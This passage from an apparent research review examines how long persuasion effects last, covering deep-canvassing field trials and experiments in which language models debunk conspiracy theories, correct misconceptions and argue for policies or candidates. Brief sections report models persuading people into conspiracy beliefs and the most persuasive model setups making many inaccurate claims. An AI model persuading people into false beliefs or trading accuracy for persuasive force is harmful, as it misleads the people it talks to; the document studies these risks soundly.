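The effects lasted through a midterm election campaign in which President Trump repeatedly warned voters about a caravan of migrants, but the study was too small to tell whether the effects were fading. The interval for the effect on policy support runs from about 0.06 to 0.16 after a week and from 0.02 to 0.14 in the final survey, so the true effect could have stayed the same or fallen by more than half.

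Without the stories, the conversation had almost no effect. Its average effect across all surveys and questions was 0.02, not distinguishable from zero, compared with 0.08 for the full version. The difference between the two versions was statistically significant. In the final survey, the full version was still clearly ahead on policy support, by 0.07, but its advantage on prejudice had shrunk to 0.03 and was no longer significant.

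The full conversation lasted 11 minutes on average and the version without stories only 5, so people might have responded to the extra time and attention rather than to the stories. Kalla and Broockman reply that filling the gap with more arguments would have made it impossible to tell whether the stories had helped or the extra arguments had hurt. They also point to their second experiment, in which a longer conversation worked no better than a shorter one. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because both conversations in that experiment included a story.

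#### Transgender people, at the door and by phone

The second experiment took place in Atlanta, Cleveland, Jacksonville and Scottsdale in 2016. Canvassers showed some voters a video in which a transgender woman described how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's toilets until other customers intervened. The canvassers discussed the video without judging the voters' reactions, but did not tell stories of their own or ask for the voters' stories. With other voters, they discussed the video in the same way, and also told their own stories and asked for the voters'.

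Both versions reduced prejudice and increased support for protective policies, and both effects were still present after a month, although the video-only effect on policy had become borderline significant (p < .07). The effects were about the same on questions asked after an opposing ad. The two versions did not differ significantly, but the margin of error was large enough that one could be meaningfully better. The video-only conversation was effective even though few voters in it described an experience of their own, so the analogy with the voter's life does not seem essential.

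In the third experiment, canvassers phoned people in the same four areas whom they had not reached in person. The calls averaged less than seven minutes and reduced prejudice by 0.05 standard deviations after a week and 0.06 after a month. The effect on policy support was 0.03 both times, which was significant only when the researchers averaged the two surveys.

The next table compares these results with the Miami experiment. Each effect is an average across all of a trial's surveys and everyone who came to the door or answered the phone, including people who ended the conversation early.

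| Trial and type of conversation | People reached | Last survey | People in last survey | Average effect, in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, transgender people | 501 | 3 months | 385 | 0.16 |
| Immigrants, full conversation | 2,374 in three groups | 3–6 months | 1,384 | 0.08 |
| Immigrants, no stories | Same trial | 3–6 months | Same survey | 0.02 |
| Transgender people, personal and video stories | 1,858 in three groups | 1 month | 989 | 0.08 |
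| Transgender people, video story only | Same trial | 1 month | Same survey | 0.08 |
| Transgender people, by phone | 2,637 | 1 month | 1,897 | 0.04 |

None of the later trials found an effect as large as Miami's. Kalla and Broockman had predicted smaller effects in the second experiment because the new organisations had less practice with long conversations. Chance may also have inflated the Miami estimate, which came from a small first trial. An organisation new to the method should probably expect an effect closer to the later figure of 0.08. The effect would be higher, at 0.10 to 0.12, among people who got as far as telling the canvasser how they felt about the policy.

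#### Whose story matters

*Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) separates analogic perspective-taking from other uses of stories, including "perspective-getting", in which the voter hears about the experiences of someone in the outgroup. Its evidence supports perspective-getting, which fits the earlier result with the video. Kalla told The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, that the canvasser's story was the most important one, and that whether the story was good mattered more than who the canvasser was.

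The lasting effect probably comes more from what voters hear about someone else than from the question about their own lives, which looked like the central step in Miami. That question may still help make the conversation friendly.

### Conversations whose effects faded

Other teams have found less durable effects. In *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025), Brock-Petroshius and Gilens tested whether deep canvassing increased support for reducing the number of people in jail and for related policies. The experiment had a placebo group and three follow-up surveys. Canvassers discussed racism against Black people in the criminal justice system in half of the persuasive conversations and did not mention race in the rest.

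Both kinds of conversation increased support for the policies a week later, but the effects were "limited in their durability", both after people had seen an opposing message and after six months. In Miami and in the later experiments on transgender people, by contrast, the effect stayed about the same size after people saw an opposing ad.

*Changing Dominant Carceral Attitudes* appears to be an earlier account of the same trial. It describes more than 1,400 conversations with registered voters in mostly white neighbourhoods, so a lack of conversations is unlikely to explain the weaker persistence, and the subject may be a better explanation. The earlier trials asked voters to think more kindly of a stigmatised group, and support for a policy followed. A voter can sympathise with people in jail and still believe that releasing them would make the streets less safe. A counter-message can easily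 revive that worry. This trial also followed people for longer, and Broockman and Kalla might have found fading too if they had returned to Miami after six months.

The Assembly describes the null result on abortion as the only one Broockman and Kalla have had with deep canvassing. This result is evidence about which issues the method works on, not about how long its effects last.

Friendly conversation alone does not guarantee a lasting effect either. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls. Each pair spent about twelve minutes describing their perfect day. The researchers told some participants that their partner supported the other party and told the rest nothing about their partner's politics. Everyone had the same kind of conversation, so the experiment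 isolated the effect of knowing the partner's party.

In the first study, with 478 people, that knowledge made participants feel 9 degrees warmer towards voters of the other party. Three months later the effect had disappeared, falling from 0.34 standard deviations to −0.02. Participants had also become more likely to think the other side respected them, but that effect disappeared too. A study of this size could miss a small remaining effect, but there is no sign of one.

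The 9-degree gain was almost as large as the 10-point gain in Miami, and the conversations were about as long, but only the Miami effect was still detectable at three months. A large first effect is therefore a poor guide to how long the change will last. Santoro and Broockman had predicted the fading, partly because their participants went straight back to the social circles that had fostered their dislike, and partly because the conversations lacked the steps that canvassers' scripts include to make change last, such as having people think hard about the issue.

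In a second study, some pairs discussed what they liked about their own party or disliked about the other. These conversations did not significantly increase warmth towards the other side, but conversations about a perfect day again did.

CIVICA's *Bridging the divide*, an article from an alliance of European universities, describes an experiment in which conversations between untrained strangers who supported different parties reduced hostility. The reduction persisted for three months, unlike the effect in the previous experiment, and the difference remains unexplained. Participants had expected the conversations to be uncomfortable but enjoyed them as much as conversations with their own side.

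### Language models as deep canvassers

Deep canvassing is labor-intensive because canvassers need training, most people do not answer the door, and each conversation takes one canvasser's full attention. Researchers have begun to test whether deep canvassing also works as a text chat with a language model. These experiments include a survey right after the conversation, which the doorstep trials lacked.

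Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to chat with a language model about either immigration or smartphones (*Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*). The immigration chat immediately reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and increased support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election season, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 0–100 scale (p = .005, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 4 points).

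The share of the effect that survived is less clear. *Deep canvassing using AI*, an earlier version of the paper, put it at 30 to 40 percent. If 2.56 points were 30 to 40 percent of the original effect, that effect would have been between 6.4 and 8.5 points. For this to equal 0.12 standard deviations, one standard deviation would have to be at least 53 points, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100. The two versions must therefore use different calculations of the later effect. With a more ordinary standard deviation of 25 points, the original effect would have been about 3 points, and most of it would have remained. The experiment is good evidence that some of the effect lasted for five weeks, but the share could be anywhere from a third to nearly all of it.

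Costello and colleagues also used a language model to classify the chats. Attitudes changed most when the model asked about the person's experience with immigrants, the person said they had none, and the model then told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges of information alone did not predict change. The researchers did not randomise which chats followed this pattern, so people who were easier to persuade may have been more willing to cooperate with the model. The pattern is still consistent with the doorstep evidence that a story about someone in the outgroup matters more than a story from the voter.

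In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o talk to people about transgender rights. They modeled its instructions on deep canvassing, telling it to draw out each person's values, show respect for them, avoid arguing and build common ground. They also told it to fit its case to the moral concerns, such as fairness or respect for authority, that the person had rated as important in an earlier questionnaire. Each chat had about six exchanges.

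The researchers assigned 2,877 people to the chat or to no conversation and surveyed them again a week later. The estimates below adjust for earlier attitudes and for dropouts.

| Outcome | Straight after (95% interval) | One week later (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards transgender people, 0–100 | 3.9 (2.4 to 5.5) | 1.7 (−0.7 to 4.7) |
| Agreement with transgender rights, index | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.16) | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |
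| Willingness to take action, index | 0.23 (0.15 to 0.31) | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.17) |

Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the effects weakened considerably within a week. That fairly describes warmth, which kept about 43 percent of its gain, and willingness to sign a petition or share a message, which kept less than a fifth. But the estimated effect on agreement with transgender rights hardly changed. It lost statistical significance because more than half of the participants did not return for the second survey, which widened the confidence interval.

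The design gives other reasons for caution. About 12 percent of the people assigned to the chat quit before the first outcome questions, compared with 1.5 percent of the comparison group. The comparison group also had no placebo conversation, so some of the immediate effect may come from spending several minutes with a polite chatbot. This is especially likely for willingness to act, because the model was told to end by suggesting action, and the survey then asked people whether they would act.

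The two experiments differed in topic, the model's instructions, comparison group and length of follow-up, so they cannot show whether the effects of a conversation with a model last as long as those of a conversation with a person. Neither compared a model with human canvassers or followed people for as long as the Miami study did.

### Objections to the evidence

Respondents may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted (demand effects), since the surveys rely on people's own reports. Broockman and Kalla hid the link between the survey and the canvass, and when they read respondents' comments, they found nobody who suspected a connection.

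Kalla and Broockman add that the conversation without stories had no effect on attitudes towards immigrants. Like the null result on abortion, this is a good argument against the idea that people answered out of a general wish to please. It is a weaker argument against the idea that they answered out of gratitude towards a particular canvasser, since an 11-minute exchange of personal stories creates more goodwill than 5 minutes of argument. But that gratitude would have to last for months and influence answers to a survey that seems unrelated to the canvasser.

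Small follow-up samples are a more serious limitation. The Miami estimates at three months come from fewer than 400 people. The immigration trial had more than three times as many, but they were divided among three groups and the effect it was designed to detect was smaller. In that trial and in the second experiment, more than 40 percent of the people canvassers reached did not answer the final survey. Kalla and Broockman found no sign that different kinds of people dropped out of the treated and comparison groups. People who were older, white or politically active were somewhat more likely to stay in the study, but weighting the results to correct for this usually made the estimated effects slightly larger.

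The remaining objection is that the strongest evidence comes from two researchers, Broockman and Kalla, who ran the Miami experiment, the three experiments that followed and the research on narrative strategies. They have published their data and code, as well as results that disappoint supporters of canvassing, including the abortion trial and the review that found almost no effect of late campaign contact. They also helped expose the problems in LaCour's data. This makes selective reporting or carelessness less likely, but a flaw in the design their trials share could still affect all their results, so results from other teams are important. So far, those teams have confirmed that doorstep deep canvassing changes attitudes for at least a week, and that a language model's imitation of it can have effects after five weeks. The one team that measured attitudes after six months found that little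 of the change was secure by then.

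## Debunking dialogues: language models, conspiracy theories and false beliefs

Debunking dialogues consist almost entirely of arguments, which had almost no effect without stories in the deep canvassing trial on immigration. Yet in the best-known test of debunking dialogues, people who became less sure of a conspiracy theory were still less sure two months later. The researchers are correcting that study, and later experiments have found smaller effects or effects that faded more.

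### The original experiments

Many psychologists would have expected such a conversation to fail. According to one influential account, people adopt conspiracy theories to meet psychological needs, such as feeling safe, certain or in control, and disregard evidence against a belief they rely on. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that nobody had given believers good enough evidence. Committed believers often know a lot about their theory, and their reasons for believing it may differ, so a standard rebuttal will miss much of what convinced them.

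Their experiments had five steps.

1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory they find credible, and then the evidence or events that led them to believe it.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, condenses the theory into one sentence.
3. The participant rates that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true).
4. The participant has three rounds of conversation with the model. For 60 percent of people, chosen at random, the model argues against the theory. The rest discuss American healthcare, their experiences with firefighters, or whether they prefer cats or dogs.
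5. The participant rates the same sentence again.

Before each dialogue, the researchers gave the model the participant's theory, their reasons for believing it and their rating of how strongly they believed it, and told the model to persuade the participant that the theory was wrong. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies were often hundreds of words long.

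The analysis covered only people who described a real conspiracy theory and did not rate it below 50.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2024 | February and March 2024 |
| Effect on belief in the person's own theory | 16.8 points (13.8 to 19.7) | 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7) |
| Fall in belief, debunking group | 21% | 19% |
| Fall in belief, comparison group | 1% | 3% |
| Follow-ups | 10 days and 2 months | None |

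Study 1 opened with a questionnaire about 15 well-known conspiracy theories, which might have led people to report beliefs they would not otherwise have thought of. Study 2 dropped this questionnaire, asked about conspiracy theories more neutrally, and stopped participants from pasting in text that another AI might have written. A smaller experiment with participants from a less attentive pool found an effect of 11 points.

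These are large effects for an eight-minute conversation, but most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards. The figures for Study 1 imply that average belief in the debunking group fell from about 82 to about 65. Only 27.4 percent of the group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 percent of the comparison group.

The dialogue reduced belief in nearly every kind of theory, including claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election (by 10.6 points) and theories about COVID-19 (by 11.8 points). The effect was smaller among people who said the theory was important to how they understood the world, falling to 5.8 points (interval 0.3 to 11.4) among those who gave the highest importance rating. People who trusted AI or public institutions more changed their minds more.

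A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the model's conversations as true and the other as misleading. About 1 percent of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments. The dialogue did not detectably reduce their belief, but they were too few for a precise estimate.

There is less evidence on behaviour. People in the debunking group said they were more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted the theory and to ignore or argue with its supporters. The researchers also tried to measure an action by having GPT-4 Turbo write each person a petition against the theory and inviting them to sign it. They dropped this measure because many of the petitions did not oppose the theory. For example, someone who thought the government was hiding aliens could sign a call for more openness about aliens.

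### Two months later

The evidence that the effect lasts comes only from Study 1. Of its 774 participants, 631 answered the survey after 10 days and 529 answered after two months. By two months, 32 percent of the debunking group and 31 percent of the comparison group had dropped out. In the debunking group, those who left had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed.

Costello and colleagues found no significant change in belief between the end of the conversation and either follow-up. At two months the change was 0.03 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 2.3, so belief is unlikely to have rebounded by more than about a seventh of the original effect.

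It is less clear whether this change was in people's average belief or in the gap between the groups, which is what retention measures. The article describes a statistical model with terms for group and for time, which suggests that the estimate concerns average belief.

Two other results do compare the groups. In one check, the researchers assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief. The effect was still 12.7 points (9.5 to 15.9), about three quarters of its immediate size. The researchers report that 14 percent of people were missing, which is close to the dropout at 10 days but less than half the dropout at two months, so this check may not cover the later survey. In a rougher calculation for two months, if 32 percent of both groups had returned to their original beliefs and everyone else had kept the full effect, about 11.4 points would remain,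 or two thirds of the immediate effect.

The other result concerns the well-known theories that each person had believed at the start, excluding the one discussed with the model. Belief in these fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and by 3.3 in the comparison group, a difference of about 6.1 points. Two months later the difference was 5.3 points (2.3 to 8.4), so nearly 90 percent of it seems to have lasted. This spillover is small, but it was measured by comparing randomly assigned groups.

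### The expression of concern and the corrected data

In June 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while the journal investigates. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a summary from the journal's publisher, reports that the article and the analysis code had different rules for excluding participants, and that a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset.

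A sign of the first problem was visible in the accepted manuscript. It reports that 1,190 people began Study 1 and lists how many were excluded for each reason. Subtracting the exclusions leaves 753 people, but the manuscript gives the final sample as 774.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand gave *Science* their raw data and a corrected analysis. They reported that the new results matched the original ones in "direction, statistical significance, and substantive size". The journal was still checking that assessment when it published the notice. Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings or conclusions would change, but he declined to give details during the review (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

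On 29 September 2026 the three researchers posted corrected data in a new version of their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs* (2024). The corrected samples contain 748 people in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The original abstract gave a total of 2,190.

The immediate effect will probably remain after the correction. In Study 1 it was about 11 times its standard error, so losing 26 people from a sample of 774 cannot remove it unless far more people moved in and out of the sample than the totals suggest. The archive's abstract still reports a fall of about 20 percent that remained after two months.

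The follow-up results are less certain because they come from fewer people. *Science* does not appear to have published the correction as of early October 2026, and the archive's description contains no corrected persistence figures, so the two-month figures above are the original ones. The new data files include the answers from both follow-ups, so other researchers can recalculate the persistence figures.

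Unlike LaCour, these researchers could supply their original data, and they reported the errors to the journal. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments. The news report gives no effect sizes or follow-up results from Dartmouth, so his account is stronger evidence for the immediate effect than for how long it lasts.

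### Misconceptions about psychology

Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, tested whether a debunking dialogue has lasting effects on ordinary factual mistakes. They recruited 375 people who believed at least one of 16 misconceptions about psychology, such as the idea that we use only 10 percent of our brains. Each person explained why they held their strongest misconception. Some then discussed it with Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to correct it. Others read a textbook-style passage that explained the relevant science without naming the misconception, and the rest had a neutral chat.

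Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed this experiment. The table gives their estimates of the differences between groups in belief in the misconception. The middle column is the difference between the other two.

| | Dialogue compared with neutral chat | Passage compared with neutral chat | Dialogue compared with passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after | 36.6 points lower | 26.8 lower | 9.8 lower |
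| 10 days | 29.6 lower | 16.7 lower | 12.9 lower |
| 2 months | 20.8 lower | 12.6 lower | 8.2 lower |
| Retention at 2 months | 57% | 47% | 84% |

The dialogue's effect was more than twice as large as in the conspiracy experiments, but it faded more, largely because belief also fell in the neutral group. By two months, 20 percent of the neutral group had dropped out, compared with 12 percent of the dialogue group and 8 percent of those who read the passage.

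The way the researchers chose each person's misconception may explain part of the neutral group's decline. They used the statement that the person rated highest out of 16, and that rating will often have been higher than the person's usual view. Straight after the chat, people could probably remember their rating and repeat it. Ten days later, they were more likely to rate the statement afresh, and lower. If so, the immediate gap was partly an artefact, and the true retention was higher than 57 percent.

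Belief rebounded by 6.0 points in the dialogue group and by 4.5 points among people who read the passage, a difference well within the margin of error. The dialogue produced a bigger change than the passage, but there is no good evidence that the change was more durable. People rated the dialogue more engaging, at 85 out of 100 against 75 for the passage, but this did not noticeably slow the rebound.

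Corbett and Tangen found no spillover. Belief in the other 15 misconceptions was about the same in all three groups at every survey. They had suggested beforehand that there might be no spillover, because conspiracy theories tend to support one another as parts of a worldview, while someone can be wrong about brain capacity and lie detection for unrelated reasons.

### Conspiracy theories about breaking news

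The theories in the original experiments were mostly old, and skeptics had already collected a great deal of evidence about them. In the days after an event, a model has much less evidence to draw on. The experiments on the assassination attempt against Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025 tested debunking under these conditions, with 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, who held conspiratorial views of the events.

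Both events happened after Google had trained the Gemini models used in the experiments, so Costello and colleagues added a summary of the news to the models' instructions. The summary separated confirmed facts from debunked rumours and open questions. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model still claimed that nobody had murdered him. The researchers kept these conversations in the analysis because dropping them would have made the groups less comparable.

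The dialogues reduced belief in the person's own theory by 7.0 points for Trump and 7.5 for Kirk compared with a chat about pets, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with reading a list of 15 facts about the event. The list alone therefore reduced belief by only about a point.

These effects are roughly half the size of those in the 2024 article. A shortage of evidence may explain only part of the difference. In the Trump conversations, the model relied less on facts and more on questions and appeals for caution. Investigators had released more information about Kirk's killer, and the model argued about his case much as it would about an older theory, but the effect was hardly any larger. The effects may also be smaller because participants believed less to begin with. On average they started at about 64 on the conspiracy measures, well below the level in Study 1.

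Neither experiment can show how long the debunking lasted, because the researchers never asked again about the original theory. They asked about new events instead, to see whether people had become more skeptical in general.

Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found a gunman hiding on Trump's property. The researchers surveyed 270 of the original believers about this second incident. In the debunking group, the odds of believing that only a powerful few would ever know the truth were about half those in the comparison groups (odds ratio 0.52, interval 0.31 to 0.84). The result was similar for the belief that the truth would stay hidden from most people. Both results compare the groups as randomly assigned, and weighting for dropout barely changed them. However, the researchers had not registered the study in advance, so they could have chosen among many analyses after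 seeing the data.

The Kirk follow-up had two registered analyses. The first compared the assigned groups and found no detectable effect on beliefs about the church shooting in Michigan. It also found a 3.3-point effect on general conspiracy beliefs, but this did not hold after weighting for dropout. The second estimated a persistence coefficient, which was significant for both kinds of belief, at 12 and 19 percent respectively.

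The Kirk follow-up deserves more weight than the Trump one because it had more than three times as many participants and a plan fixed in advance. It leaves unproven the claim that debunking makes people skeptical of the next conspiracy theory. A small effect on general beliefs is still plausible, since the estimate is close to the spillover in Study 1.

### Which part of the dialogue lowers belief

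In a debunking dialogue, the model presents evidence, but it is also polite and takes the person's reasons seriously, and some people may regard it as neutral because it is a machine. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025), in *Just the facts*, tried to separate these influences by testing eight versions of the dialogue with 1,297 participants.

Most of the changes did not eliminate the effect. According to Corbett and Tangen's summary, it disappeared when the model had to persuade people without using evidence or rational argument, but remained when the model simply provided relevant facts without trying to persuade.

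The effect does not seem to depend on people believing they are talking to an AI either. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this with 955 people in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. The dialogue still reduced belief when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

This is almost the reverse of the pattern in deep canvassing, but debunking is meant to change beliefs, while deep canvassing is meant to change attitudes. Evidence can contradict the claims in a theory about the moon landing, but coldness towards immigrants need not depend on any particular claim. The fact-checks from the 2020 election also changed beliefs far more than attitudes.

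Tailoring facts to the person seems to matter more for some false beliefs than for others. The general list of facts about the Trump and Kirk shootings had very little effect, whereas the general passage about psychology had almost three quarters of the dialogue's effect. This is possibly because people who believe the 10 percent myth are all making much the same mistake, so one explanation can work for most of them. People who suspect a plot may each have noticed a different suspicious detail. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments used different models and materials.

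*Just the facts* identifies what makes belief fall during the conversation. The same thing may also keep belief down, but showing this would require an experiment that follows the different versions over time. The psychology experiment gives reason to doubt it, since belief rebounded in both corrective groups even though both had received good evidence.

### Talking people into false beliefs

Costello and a larger group of co-authors report in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) that the method can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues cite this finding, which concerns well-established theories, when they warn that others could use the technique to spread new ones. The 2024 article had raised a related concern, that a model free to invent evidence might be more persuasive than one that has to stick to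 the truth.

The follow-ups described so far all tracked people whom a model had tried to talk out of a belief, so they can't show whether a false belief that a model has created will last. The results may not carry over, because most news reports agree with people who give up a conspiracy theory, while people who have just adopted one will often be contradicted unless they start spending time with other believers.

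An experiment by Vicente and others, described by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, offers some indirect evidence on whether errors learned from an AI persist without its advice. Eighty-six medical students classified simulated cases. Some had advice from an AI that was usually right but consistently wrong about one kind of difficult case. When all the students then worked without advice, those who had received it earlier got 26 percent of the difficult cases wrong, compared with 1 percent of the others. They also extended the AI's error to new, ambiguous cases, choosing the answer it implied 76 percent of the time, against 39 percent in the comparison group.

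The students learned the error from repeated advice rather than from an argument, and the experiment does not show whether they would still have made it months later. But they kept making it after the AI's advice stopped, and nothing in the task indicated that they had learned a false rule.

### Whether the underlying needs bring the belief back

Robbie Sutton, one of the psychologists who developed the needs account of conspiracy belief, has objected that debunking leaves the underlying needs in place. A person who feels powerless before the conversation will still feel powerless afterwards. If the theory was helping them cope, they might return to it or find another that also helps.

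The follow-ups show little sign that beliefs drifted back. In Study 1, belief barely changed in the two months after the conversation. The needs account predicts that psychology misconceptions should stay corrected more easily than conspiracy theories, since nobody has an obvious emotional need to think that we use 10 percent of our brains. But it was the misconceptions that rebounded, although the experiments differ in too many ways for this to be a direct test.

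People also did not seem to replace one theory with another. Two months later, the debunking group in Study 1 believed less strongly in other conspiracy theories. In the follow-ups on later events, the debunking group was either less suspicious or no different.

*Just the facts* makes it unlikely that the conversation itself met the needs for a while by giving people attention and respect. A model that tried to persuade without evidence could still give people both, but it had no effect.

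These results are evidence against conspiracy beliefs returning within two months. They are much weaker evidence about longer periods, when a job loss or a frightening event could make an old theory attractive again. The studies also did not measure whether people's needs had changed. The corrected follow-up figures could weaken the evidence, but they would have to differ substantially from the originals to reverse the conclusion.

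Sutton's objection is more convincing as an explanation of why some people were hard to persuade at all. Nearly three quarters of the debunking group in Study 1 still rated their belief at or above the midpoint after the conversation, and the effect was smallest among those who considered their theory most important. The participants were also paid survey-takers who had agreed to a conversation. People who organise their social lives around a conspiracy theory probably have the most to lose by giving it up, and they are the least likely to agree to talk with a chatbot that argues against it.

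## Conversations with language models about policies, candidates and donations

The effect of debunking dialogues on belief in conspiracy theories did not seem to fade over two months. But when a language model argues for a policy or a candidate, more than half of the effect seems to disappear within about a month, though a small part can still be detectable after most of a year.

### One month after a conversation about policy

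*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* describes three experiments conducted with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with statements about British politics, chatted with a language model that argued for an assigned position, and then rated the statements again. The 19 models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most capable at the time. Chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

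Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by a language model instead of chatting with one. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41 percent) further than its message did. For GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.60 points (52 percent). These figures imply that the messages moved people by about 7 points, roughly as much as the newspaper op-eds discussed earlier, and that the conversations moved them by a little over 10.

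The researchers surveyed people again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o. For conversations about ten issues from opinion polls, 36 percent of the effect on attitudes remained. For a second set, which covered hundreds of issues, 42 percent remained.

Both remaining effects were significant at the 0.001 level, so each estimate is at least 3.3 times its standard error, and its 95 percent interval extends at most 60 percent of the estimate in either direction. For the first set of conversations, the interval for retention could therefore run from about 14 to 58 percent at the widest.

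The one-month figures are for conversations, so conversations have been shown to outperform written messages only in their immediate effect. The op-eds also still had an effect after a month. If the effects of written messages fade more slowly than those of conversations, much of the conversations' advantage could be gone by then.

The researchers also varied how the models argued. Models told to supply facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to use deep canvassing did significantly worse than those told only to be persuasive. This result does not contradict the doorstep trials, because most of the issues were not about prejudice and a model has no experiences of its own to share. It also covers only the immediate effect.

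Models that gave more facts were often less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of its claims inaccurate.

### Elections in three countries

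Conversations about candidates are a harder test of whether attitude change lasts than conversations about policies, because political parties give voters a reason to return to their old view. Lin and colleagues ran experiments before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. They also tested persuasion about a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics.

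In the American experiment, researchers randomly assigned 2,306 participants to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or one that argued for Donald Trump. Each participant named either the policy issue or the personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to them. The model, part of a system that included GPT-4o and the search-based Perplexity, then made its case over about three rounds. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). In a press release on the article, Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may differ in a real campaign.

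The conversations moved preferences by about 3 points in the United States and around 10 in Canada and Poland, according to the referees' reports and researchers' replies that *Nature* published as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. Among 501 participants in Massachusetts, the effect was about 10 to 23 points, depending on people's initial views of the measure. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference.

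The researchers surveyed the American participants again an average of 41 days later and reported that about 34 percent of the effect remained, or about one of the original 3 points on a 100-point scale. The widely quoted 34 percent figure comes from the contest with the smallest effect.

The 34 percent is probably a persistence coefficient rather than retention, because Lin and colleagues presented that coefficient as a measure of persistence and defended it with simulations. That choice would be understandable, because a comparison of at most 2,306 people could easily miss a one-point difference. But random error in people's answers can by itself produce a coefficient that large, so the figure is weak evidence that a third of the effect lasted.

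The referees' questions about the follow-up mostly concerned who returned for it. One asked how many people had dropped out after a month, and whether those who stayed in the conversation were already more open to language models. Another noted that the study had not measured real behaviour, such as turnout or donations. Lin and colleagues replied that dropout did not differ between the groups, but this referee still asked for a diagram showing exclusions, dropouts and the share who returned.

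Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu of the University of Amsterdam found that the code reproduced the main results. They said they were not comfortable fully evaluating the more advanced methods, including the simulations, and suggested that a statistical expert look at them. In the published reports, no referee asked whether the two groups still differed at follow-up. By the last round of review, all the referees were satisfied.

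In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the article, Vargiu and Nai treated the one-third figure as evidence that the shifts were not merely volatile and inconsequential. A direct comparison of the groups would be better evidence for that conclusion than a coefficient.

### AI compared with human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues compared language models with people who were good at persuading, and later measured how much of each effect remained. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran three experiments on attitudes to ten British policy proposals, followed by a fourth on donations. Participants chatted by text with a person or an AI, and the researchers did not tell them which. The policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The comparison group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic.

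The researchers used six models across the experiments, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the policy experiments, they told every model to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

The human persuaders came from several sources:

- **Random laypeople** were ordinary survey participants with no special preparation.
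- **Selected laypeople** were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament.
- **Elite debaters** had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time.
- **Coached debaters** were 43 of the same debaters, who came back after two four-hour sessions with a training tool. It let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their own earlier conversations.
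- **Professional canvassers** worked for a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Immediate effect, in points (95% interval) | AI's advantage, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
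| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached debaters | 43 | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

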